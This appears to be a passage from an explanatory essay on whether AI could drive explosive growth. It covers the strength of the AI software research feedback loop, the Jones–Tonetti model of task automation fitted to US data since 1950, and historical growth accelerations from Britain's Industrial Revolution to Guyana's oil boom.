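Adding researchers also can't always shorten a sequence of steps. A million AI researchers working for one day supply about as much labour as a thousand working for nearly three years. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the thousand will get much further. This dependence lowers λ in the knowledge equation. Faster AI researchers would help more than additional copies, although neither would make the experiments run faster.

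The usual model also assumes that many weak researchers can do the work of a few strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. In this model, greater efficiency lets AI do more work on tasks it can already do, but doesn't enable it to do new ones.

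Experiments are slower outside computing, as the economist Benjamin Jones pointed out in a review of an earlier report by Davidson on explosive growth. Many theories can fit the same facts, so scientists need new observations to choose between them. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it. Jones also points out that computers have been excellent research tools for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Computers left much of the thinking to people, so this record is weaker evidence about AI that could do all of it. Such AI would still have to wait for experimental results, especially in medicine and materials.

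AI may also change which problems researchers choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. In that study, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't measure AI's effect on output. Researchers crowding into the same topics would duplicate more work.

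In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors replace each invention sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore switch to safer, smaller improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster if the smaller improvements arrive often enough.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the software loop is now. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The loop can sustain an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

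The first number is the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capability index. The third, which they put at 6.5, is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

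Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by 2026. If AI had added nothing to their productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, each point corresponds to a 9 percent gain. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half the level at which it would sustain itself.

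Even a loop of that strength, if it lasted, would eventually more than double the rate of software progress that a given growth in other research inputs produces. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. In a wider survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point.

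Other assumptions could change the answer in the opposite direction. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, each point would need to raise research effort by 7 percent, and the reported 9 percent would pass the test. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

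The feedback also appears to be strengthening. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. That seems right, because the best current estimate is below the threshold but a plausible change to a single input would move it above.

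An acceleration could also fade quickly if AI only made the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the AI models could spend up to $10,000 on computing but made only small further gains. The test was hard because people had already found so many of the improvements.

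Weak links within a single AI system could have the same effect. If training consisted of two processes that used equal resources, and AI could improve only one of them, cutting that one's resource use to zero would only double the efficiency of training. Progress would then stall.

Faster progress in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because a computer can quickly check whether a new program runs faster. New batteries and new ways of running a hospital are harder to check. AI software could therefore improve very rapidly while knowledge in most other fields grew at close to its old rate.

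## Automating goods and research together: the Jones–Tonetti model

Faster research in one field does more for growth if machines can also take over slow work elsewhere. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) combine both processes in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in production and research, while the tasks still left to people limit total output. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data since 1950 and then use it to simulate the future.

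Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed between versions of their paper. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) released the latest version in November 2026. Unless another month is given, the figures here are from the March 2026 version, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. That version predates Jones's paid job at the AI company Anthropic, which he has held since June 30, 2026, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of one of his essays.

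### How tasks pass from people to machines

In the model, production requires a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and processes 20 invoices, or $1.50 each, while a machine costs $20 an hour and processes 10, or $2 each. The firm uses the worker. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker's, and the hourly costs don't change, the machine becomes cheaper after about eight years.

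The firm gains nothing at the moment it switches, because the two then cost the same. It gains later because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. Ten years after the switch, the machine processes an invoice for about 30 percent less than a worker could. For the whole economy, this gives

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machine advantage

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at individual tasks, plus any productivity growth from other sources. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. It adds to growth in proportion to the capital share, the fraction of total cost that goes to the tasks machines do.

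The capital share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when they get better at the tasks they already do. The fall occurs because Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so tasks that become cheaper make up a smaller share of costs. The two effects have roughly balanced in American private business, where the capital share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023.

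### What automation contributed after 1950

There are no official statistics on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the share. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti call this the automation rate.

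When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks. Since every task is essential, this makes labour more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent should raise labour's productivity by 2.4 percent a year (1.7/(1 − 0.3)). In the data it rose by only 2.3 percent, after an adjustment for labour's changing share of income. Baseline growth was therefore at most −0.1 percent a year.

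TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, so improvements in machines must have contributed the other 1.3 percentage points. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did (the figures are rounded).

These results are limits because they rest on the assumption that, on average, firms automate the tasks at which people are least productive. Jones and Tonetti base this on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. The assumption is plausible and testable, but Jones and Tonetti don't test it.

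Official data count the gains from education separately, so baseline growth can be near zero even though workers are much better educated now. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that today's graduates are much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

Jones and Tonetti repeated the calculation for five industries. The last column gives the share of TFP growth that would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after the first year.

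| Sector | Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Automation rate (% a year) | Machine advantage (points, at least) | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
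| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth, because the tasks that machines already did would have become extremely cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, so even very rapid progress in machines would have added almost nothing to total TFP growth. The loss is smaller in most of the industries, partly because automation there stops in 1987 instead of 1950, so the loss has less time to build up.

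The 87 percent figure assumes that researchers would have improved the old machines just as quickly even if firms could find no new uses for them. The researchers would more likely have worked on something else. The figure divides up past growth rather than showing what a ban on automation would have done.

### Adding research to the model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the knowledge equation of semi-endogenous growth theory, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines' performance at their tasks much more than people's. When the simulation starts in 2020, the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent a year, which improves machines by 4.1 percent and people by 0.5 percent. The difference of 3.6 percentage points matches the historical gap.

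Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. Higher output makes possible more research and more machines, and the research produces ideas for better machines. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too.

Jones and Tonetti run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

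| | Past pattern continues | Computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machine advantage | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the slow simulation, a gain of 13 percent over 40 years amounts to about 0.3 extra percentage points of growth a year, well short of a sudden jump. In the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In July 2026, Bayesian Investor cited a later version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

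In the fast simulation, the growth rate more than doubles at once because Jones and Tonetti assume that every machine starts improving at the computer industry's pace in the first year. The model doesn't explain why that would happen. After that, the feedback takes about 17 years to double the growth rate again. Extrapolating from their figures suggests that the growth rate would not double within five years until the late 2040s, when it would already be above 15 percent.

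The fast simulation is not really an upper limit, although Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes. It uses only the computer industry's machine advantage and leaves out the industry's baseline growth, which accounts for up to 9 of its 12.8 percentage points of TFP growth.

### How strong the feedback is

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how much output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent:

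Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (p + m × s/(1 − s))

Here *p* and *m* are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and *s* is the long-run capital share, about 0.36. The fraction s/(1 − s) is then 0.57, which includes the effect of higher output paying for more machines. For the slow simulation,

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95

So 1 percent more research spending eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas and 0.95 percent more output per person. The extra output pays for more research, but each round of gains is a little smaller than the last. In the fast simulation, *m* is 9.96, which gives a Φ of 2.06, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

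When Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. In the simulation, which is meant to continue past patterns, the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

A Φ above 1 doesn't guarantee a quick explosion either. In their January 2026 slides, Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

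years until infinite income = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

Their Φ was then 1.40 and the starting growth rate in the formula was 1.4 percent, so the explosion would take 178 years. The software loop described earlier had weaker feedback but reached infinity in 5.5 years, because software efficiency started out tripling every year. An economy that starts out growing 1 or 2 percent a year takes far longer to accelerate.

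The slow simulation is so close to the threshold that raising the long-run capital share from 36 to 38 percent would make Φ 1.01, and growth would eventually explode. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a share of about 38 percent.

### Why opposite futures look alike until about 2100

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three alternative assumptions about the hardest tasks. If people must always do about 3 percent of tasks, the machines' tasks eventually become almost free and nearly all income goes to labour. Growth then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. In the third case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the capital share stays roughly constant.

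In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. At an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, that share would take 108 years to fall to 3 percent, and somewhat less if automation speeds up. Until then, machines have plenty of easier tasks to take over, so it makes no difference whether they can ever do the hardest ones.

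Even very good evidence on growth in the next few decades would therefore not show whether the last tasks can be automated. But if automation continues at its past pace, economists wouldn't need to know the answer to forecast growth in 2050. At the computer industry's pace, the paths separate much sooner, because only the hardest tasks are left by the middle of the century.

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, Balsinde presents the lesson as explosive growth with a 75-year delay. The delay might give humanity time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI. The fast simulation in the March version would leave less than half that time.

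### How much depends on ChatGPT's estimates

The automation rate is the most doubtful number in the model. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list up to 150 tasks that had been essential in a sector throughout the period, such as painting cars or managing the factory. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in different years, and took a simple average. They call this their "heroic measurement" and, in the January version of the paper, the key "weak link" in the results.

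If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum machine advantage in private business falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. Moving people to fewer tasks would then account for only 1.2 of the 2.3 points by which labour's productivity grew. Baseline growth could be as high as 1.1 percent, nearly enough to explain all TFP growth even if machines improved no faster than people. In computers the minimum advantage falls from 9.5 to 2.0 points, and in software it turns negative. Because these are lower limits, machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

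ChatGPT's estimate may be too high because the instructions allowed only tasks that people already did in 1950. The lists can therefore include tasks that machines took over from people, but not new tasks that people gained, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple. But if people keep finding new tasks that machines can't do, the share of tasks done by people shrinks more slowly than it does in ChatGPT's lists.

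The estimate also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Painting cars in a factory could be one entry or five, and the average gives every entry equal weight. Jones and Tonetti mention Google's Gemini as a cross-check in their slides and plan to repeat the exercise many times. Repeating it would show how much the answers vary but wouldn't correct a list that leaves out new work.

The automation rate also affects the feedback. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate version of Φ based on the automation rate *x*, in percent a year, and total output growth of 3 percent a year:

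Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

The table uses this formula to show what other values would imply.

| σ | Automation rate | Approximate Φ | Long-run growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.98 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.30 | Explosive |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 2.07 | Explosive |

The second row is the slow simulation, for which the approximation gives a Φ of just under 0.98 instead of 0.95. That small difference doubles long-run growth from 19 to about 40 percent. Halving the automation rate would make long-run growth slower than it is today. The model's long-run predictions are therefore close to worthless as forecasts, although they show clearly what the outcome depends on.

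### What changing the elasticity does

An elasticity of 0.3 is low. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, other calibrated models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January. With that value, the minimum machine advantage in private business was 6.2 points, and a simulation that continued past patterns could end in an explosion even if people always kept some tasks.

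That version also implied that TFP would have fallen without new automation after 1950, because the lost growth would have been 134 percent of actual growth. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss would be at least 57 percent of actual growth. If ChatGPT's automation rate is right, automation produced most of the growth in private business at every elasticity in this range.

The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. The January version put income in 2060 at 19 percent above the old trend, compared with 13 percent in the March version. The difference is probably small because Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the same history each time. With a higher elasticity, weak links constrain growth less, but the model still has to produce growth of about 2 percent at the start, and the feedback takes decades to build up.

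### Whether past automation can limit AI

Bayesian Investor argues that the past pace of automation is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can learn almost any task. The data end between 2017 and 2023, before such AI had much effect on the economy. Progress on cognitive tasks has been rapid since, and Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade.

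People disagree widely about how fast automation will proceed. At the historical rate, machines would take about 41 years to take over half of the tasks people still do. At 4 percent a year, that would take 17 years. Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over nearly all the tasks that matter for growth within a few years.

Jones and Tonetti answer this kind of objection mainly with the fast simulation, which they designed to represent AI as a break with the past. They also name tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In his slides, Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles. Still, he told Stanford GSB (2026) that this kind of automation "feels a little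 different" from earlier kinds.

The fast simulation only partly resolves the objection, because machines still improve smoothly in it. In the model, some tasks are harder to automate than others, and new ideas raise machine productivity on all of them in the same proportion, so a single advance can't suddenly make many hard tasks easy. If AI did that, machines might be far cheaper than people by the time firms switched, and output would jump at once. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that there is no gain at the moment of switching only if automation is smooth.

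However, Bayesian Investor's date for capable robots is a forecast, and most of the evidence for it comes from tasks on computers. The case for faster automation is much stronger for office work than for nursing or electrical repairs. The dispute is largely about how fast AI will take over new tasks. That speed also determines whether growth explodes in the model by Davidson and colleagues, which Bazzichi and colleagues contrast with this one, but neither model can predict that speed.

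### Bottlenecks that are not people

Bayesian Investor also expects the weak links after 2030 to be things like energy instead of human labour. The elasticity between tasks would then stop mattering, because people would no longer be holding back production. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do everything, so the two sides disagree mainly about when that will happen.

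But the elasticity would still matter if electricity or construction grew more slowly than computing. Machines could build more power stations, though, whereas investment can't quickly produce more people. Removing people as a bottleneck could therefore raise growth a great deal, but as in the Solow model, growth of 30 percent a year would also require much cheaper capital or much higher investment.

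One of Coey's objections to how the January version represents innovation is that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. In reality, companies have a strong reason to direct research at whatever is holding production back, because a better machine would earn the most there. Companies had the same reason in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes the results of directing research this way. The objection is a good one, but it matters mainly if AI makes research easier to direct.

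The single stock of ideas also leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI software. The values of λ and φ come from research that people did. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists combine earlier work, and λ by helping them choose better experiments. Even a modest increase in φ, from −2 to −1.5, would raise λ/(1 − φ) from 0.33 to 0.4, and Φ in the slow simulation from 0.95 to 1.14.

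Coey would also count digital workers separately from other machines, because their growing supply could offset the slow growth of human labour, the main drag in the model. He notes that people and AI often do a task together. In the model, either people or machines do each task, so a better machine never makes a person better at it. If AI helped nurses and electricians work faster, it would strengthen the weak links without replacing anyone, and growth could rise sooner than in the slow simulation.

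Better measurements of automation could narrow the disagreement fairly soon. If the historical rate continues, people will do about 17 percent of tasks in 2030. At the computer industry's pace, they will do about 14 percent. ChatGPT's estimates are probably too rough to tell those two apart. But if Bayesian Investor is right, people will be doing very few of the tasks that matter for growth by then, and that should show up even in a rough measure.

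## Past accelerations and what they show about inertia

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American history since 1950, which contains no sudden break in growth. Other countries and earlier centuries offer larger changes, six of which the table compares. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) gives the British figures, which are for output per hour. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) gives the Asian figures, which are for output per person and compare the eight years before a date with the eight years after it. The American and Guyanese figures are for total output and come from official statistics.

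| Case | Growth before (% a year) | Growth after (% a year) | Time the change took | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1800–1830 to 1856–1873 | 0.3 | 2.1 | About 50 years | New technology and coal |
| United States, 1940–1944 | 1.7 | 15 | A year or two | Idle workers and factories |
| Japan, 1958 | 5.8 | 9.0 | A few years | Foreign technology |
| South Korea, 1962 | 0.6 | 6.9 | A few years | Foreign technology |
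| China, 1978 | 1.7 | 6.7 | A few years | Reform and foreign technology |
| Guyana, 2020–2024 | About 4 | About 40 | One year | Offshore oil |

Only Britain's acceleration depended mainly on technology that was new to the world, and it was by far the slowest.

### Britain's Industrial Revolution

Economic historians once described the Industrial Revolution as a take-off. In the figures they used around 1980, labour productivity growth rose from 0.3 percent a year in 1761–1800 to 1.3 percent in 1801–1830. Those figures relied on estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962, which overstated output growth because they used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation. Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth rate sharply downwards, and later work by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues broadly confirmed their result. Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth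 century have hardly changed, according to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, so slower growth before then means that Britain started out richer than historians had thought.

| Period | Total output (% a year) | Output per hour (% a year) | TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
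| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Output per hour grew nearly four times as fast in the period after 1830 as in the period before, but averages over 25 or 30 years can't show how abruptly growth rose. Doubling a growth rate of 0.3 percent a year also takes an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2 points for modern American growth.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1760 and 1830. The famous inventions affected a small part of the economy, and steam engines took decades to become good enough for wide use. The same two factors later delayed the gains from electricity.

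The low growth figures also understate the change. Crafts (2020) points out in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that population growth tripled after 1770, to 1.1 percent a year. Going by earlier experience, this would have reduced real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but real earnings rose by about 12 percent over those 50 years.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this relationship between wages and population to estimate English productivity back to 1250. In the simplest version of their model, land is fixed, so

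growth of wages = growth of productivity − α × growth of labour

Here α measures the importance of land in production. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of workers lowers wages by about 30 percent unless productivity rises. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can't have risen much. Later in the 17th century, population and wages began to rise together.

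Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are close to Crafts's estimates of total factor productivity growth, although the methods are quite different. But Bouscasse and colleagues chose in advance to date the second acceleration to 1810, so their estimates don't show how sudden it was.

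They also identify land as the bottleneck that industrialisation removed. Before steam, most energy came from animals, people and firewood, which all need land. Coal use in England and Wales rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1850, while energy from all other sources rose by only about 60 percent. In the full model, α falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. If α had stayed constant, productivity would have had to grow by 16 percent a decade after 1800, instead of 5, to explain the same wages and population. Most of the apparent increase in productivity growth in the simpler calculation therefore came from the easing of the land shortage.

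The shift away from land is probably the closest historical parallel to AI taking over human work, because in both cases an input whose supply can grow quickly replaces one whose supply can't. Even so, land lost only about half its importance in a century.

### American mobilisation for the Second World War

Total American output was about 77 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940. Much of the increase came from people who had not been working. The number of unemployed Americans fell from about 8 million to fewer than 1 million, and many women, students and retired people also took jobs. The number of people working, including the armed forces, rose by more than a third, and the average week in manufacturing lengthened from about 38 hours to 45, so total hours of work rose by roughly half. That would account for most of the extra output if the new workers were about as productive as the existing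 ones, which is plausible because many factories had idle machines.

Alexander Field disputes the usual account that US manufacturing became much more capable during the Second World War as factories learned to build ships and aircraft ever faster. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, and by an average of 1.4 percent a year over the whole period from 1941 to 1948. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008) finds that TFP in the private nonfarm economy grew from 1941 to 1948, but more slowly than before or after.

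Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that wartime factories learned mostly about making particular weapons, which they stopped producing in 1945. He blames the fall in productivity mainly on sudden changes in what factories had to produce. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff finds Field's case against wartime "production miracles" persuasive in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*.

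Wartime productivity figures are uncertain because bombers and tanks had no ordinary market price. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because civilian goods again made up most of production by 1948. Total output also fell back after the war. From 1929 to 1947, it grew an average of about 3.4 percent a year, only slightly above the 3.1 percent average since.

The mobilisation is good evidence that a rich country can move millions of workers and convert whole industries within two years. The speed seems to have made the factories less efficient, as we would expect from installation costs and reorganisation. The mobilisation gives little reason to think that a frontier economy working near full capacity can suddenly grow faster, because it drew on idle workers, and the United States in 2026 has no comparable reserve of them.

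### Catching up in East Asia

Japan, South Korea and China started far behind the frontier. Between 1950 and 1980, Japan narrowed its gap with the United States by growing about 4.5 percentage points a year faster.

Copying can sustain such growth by shortening the adoption lag. Suppose the frontier grows by 2 percent a year and a country uses technology that is 40 years old. If its lag shrinks by two years every year, it gains three years of frontier progress annually and grows by about 6 percent. It can keep this up for 20 years, until the lag is gone. A frontier economy has no such backlog, except where its own firms have been slow to adopt what others already use.

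Western Europe shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Crafts, output per hour grew 5.8 percent a year in West Germany from 1950 to 1973, 4.8 percent in France and 3.7 percent in Britain. West Germany had started 30 percent below the British level and France 20 percent below. Both ended up ahead of Britain, so starting behind does not fully explain their faster growth.

Copying still requires investment. Increases in machines and buildings per worker accounted for a larger share of growth in East Asia than in western Europe. But East Asian countries could buy equipment from foreign manufacturers that already made it, and sell their products in much larger markets abroad. Their experience suggests that a shortage of capital need not hold growth down for long when a country invests heavily and has better methods to invest in.

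China also took only a few years to change some of the rules that had held its output far below potential. From the late 1970s, the government let farm households sell what they grew above a quota, and it later opened parts of the country to foreign firms. This gives reason to think that reform can happen quickly, but less reason to expect large gains from it in economies at the frontier, where existing rules waste much less.

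The dates are approximate. A second dataset puts the start of China's acceleration in 1981 instead of 1978, and South Korea's in 1967 instead of 1962. Japan's growth rate rose by only about half in 1958, because it was already very high.

### Guyana's oil boom

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil in December 2019, less than five years after ExxonMobil discovered a large offshore field. Total economic output grew by more than 40 percent in 2020, although the pandemic shrank the non-oil economy. By 2024, total output was about five times its 2019 level.

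Few of the usual delays applied in Guyana. Oil companies already knew how to drill in deep water, shipyards abroad built the production vessels, and the world market could absorb all the oil. Hardly anyone in the country had to change how they worked before GDP rose. The rest of the economy has also grown by more than 10 percent a year since 2022, as the government spent its oil revenue. But much of the oil income goes to foreign companies, so GDP overstates how much richer Guyanese people have become.

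Guyana shows that one new industry can multiply a country's output if it is large enough relative to the rest of the economy. To do the same, the United States would need a new industry about as large as today's entire world economy. Other countries could not equip an industry that size or buy all of its output.

### How often growth accelerates and how long it lasts

Famous cases give a misleading idea of how common accelerations are and what causes them, so Hausmann and colleagues searched the records of 110 countries for every acceleration that began between 1957 and 1992. To count, growth in output per person had to rise by at least 2 percentage points and average at least 3.5 percent over the next eight years. Output also had to end up above its previous peak, which excluded recoveries from earlier declines.

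"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) found 83 accelerations in 60 countries. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, and a typical country had about a one in four chance of an acceleration in any decade. So growth rates often change quickly in countries behind the technological frontier.

The United States appears once, in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent. That year began in a recession, which exaggerates the apparent break at the frontier. American growth was much steadier when measured between cyclical peaks.

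Economic reforms predicted growth accelerations poorly. Only 14.5 percent of accelerations came with or soon after a major economic liberalisation, and only 18 percent of liberalisations came with or soon before an acceleration. The second figure is about what chance would produce. Hausmann and colleagues counted a match if growth accelerated between one year before a reform and five years after it. Since a country had, on average, a 2.7 percent chance of starting an acceleration in any given year, about 17 percent of these seven-year windows would contain one anyway.

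Their full statistical model, which also included political changes and export prices, did little better. It gave the accelerations that happened an average probability of 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the whole sample. Reform did make lasting accelerations more likely, while sharp improvements in export prices predicted only accelerations that faded. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that most accelerations have local and often small causes.

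The number of accelerations depends on the definition. Using five-year periods instead of eight gives 125, and using ten-year periods gives 37. Some of the data are also unreliable. One source shows Haiti's growth rising by 15 percentage points in 1990, and another shows it falling by nearly 4. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* criticizes the definition for missing India's strong growth since the early 1990s, because the rate never jumped by 2 points. This omission matters for studying development, but not for measuring how often growth changes suddenly.

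Fast growth often fades. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the accelerations for at least several years after the first eight. Growth stayed above 2 percent a year in 37 of these, fell below that but stayed positive in 16, and turned negative in the other 16.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Periods of growth above 6 percent a year typically lasted about nine years, after which growth fell to near the world average of 2 percent. China's was the longest, slightly longer than Taiwan's. This regression to the mean happens partly because very fast growth is usually due in part to luck, such as high export prices, which doesn't last.

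*Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses* (Pritchett 2016) contrasts rich countries' steady growth of about 2 percent a year with the booms and busts elsewhere. *Trillions Gained and Lost* therefore measures a boom's effect against expected growth after allowing for regression to the mean, instead of assuming that earlier growth would have continued.

For AI, this means a few years of unusually fast growth would be weak evidence of a lasting change. But regression to the mean describes how countries move around an average that has been fairly stable since 1950. It doesn't rule out a higher average, and the average has clearly risen over a much longer period.

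### Acceleration over thousands of years

Michael Kremer explained the long-run rise in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people produce more inventions, and before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of higher incomes. In the simplest version of the theory, the population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size:

growth of population = k × population

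Between 1800 and 1960, world population grew from about 0.9 billion to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose from about 0.6 to 2 percent. Both more than tripled, as the theory predicts. Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, which is also their order by size.

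If the growth rate keeps rising in this way, the population becomes infinite after 1/g years, where *g* is the current growth rate. At 2 percent a year, that takes 50 years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data, and it reached infinity in November 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent a year, because richer people have fewer children.

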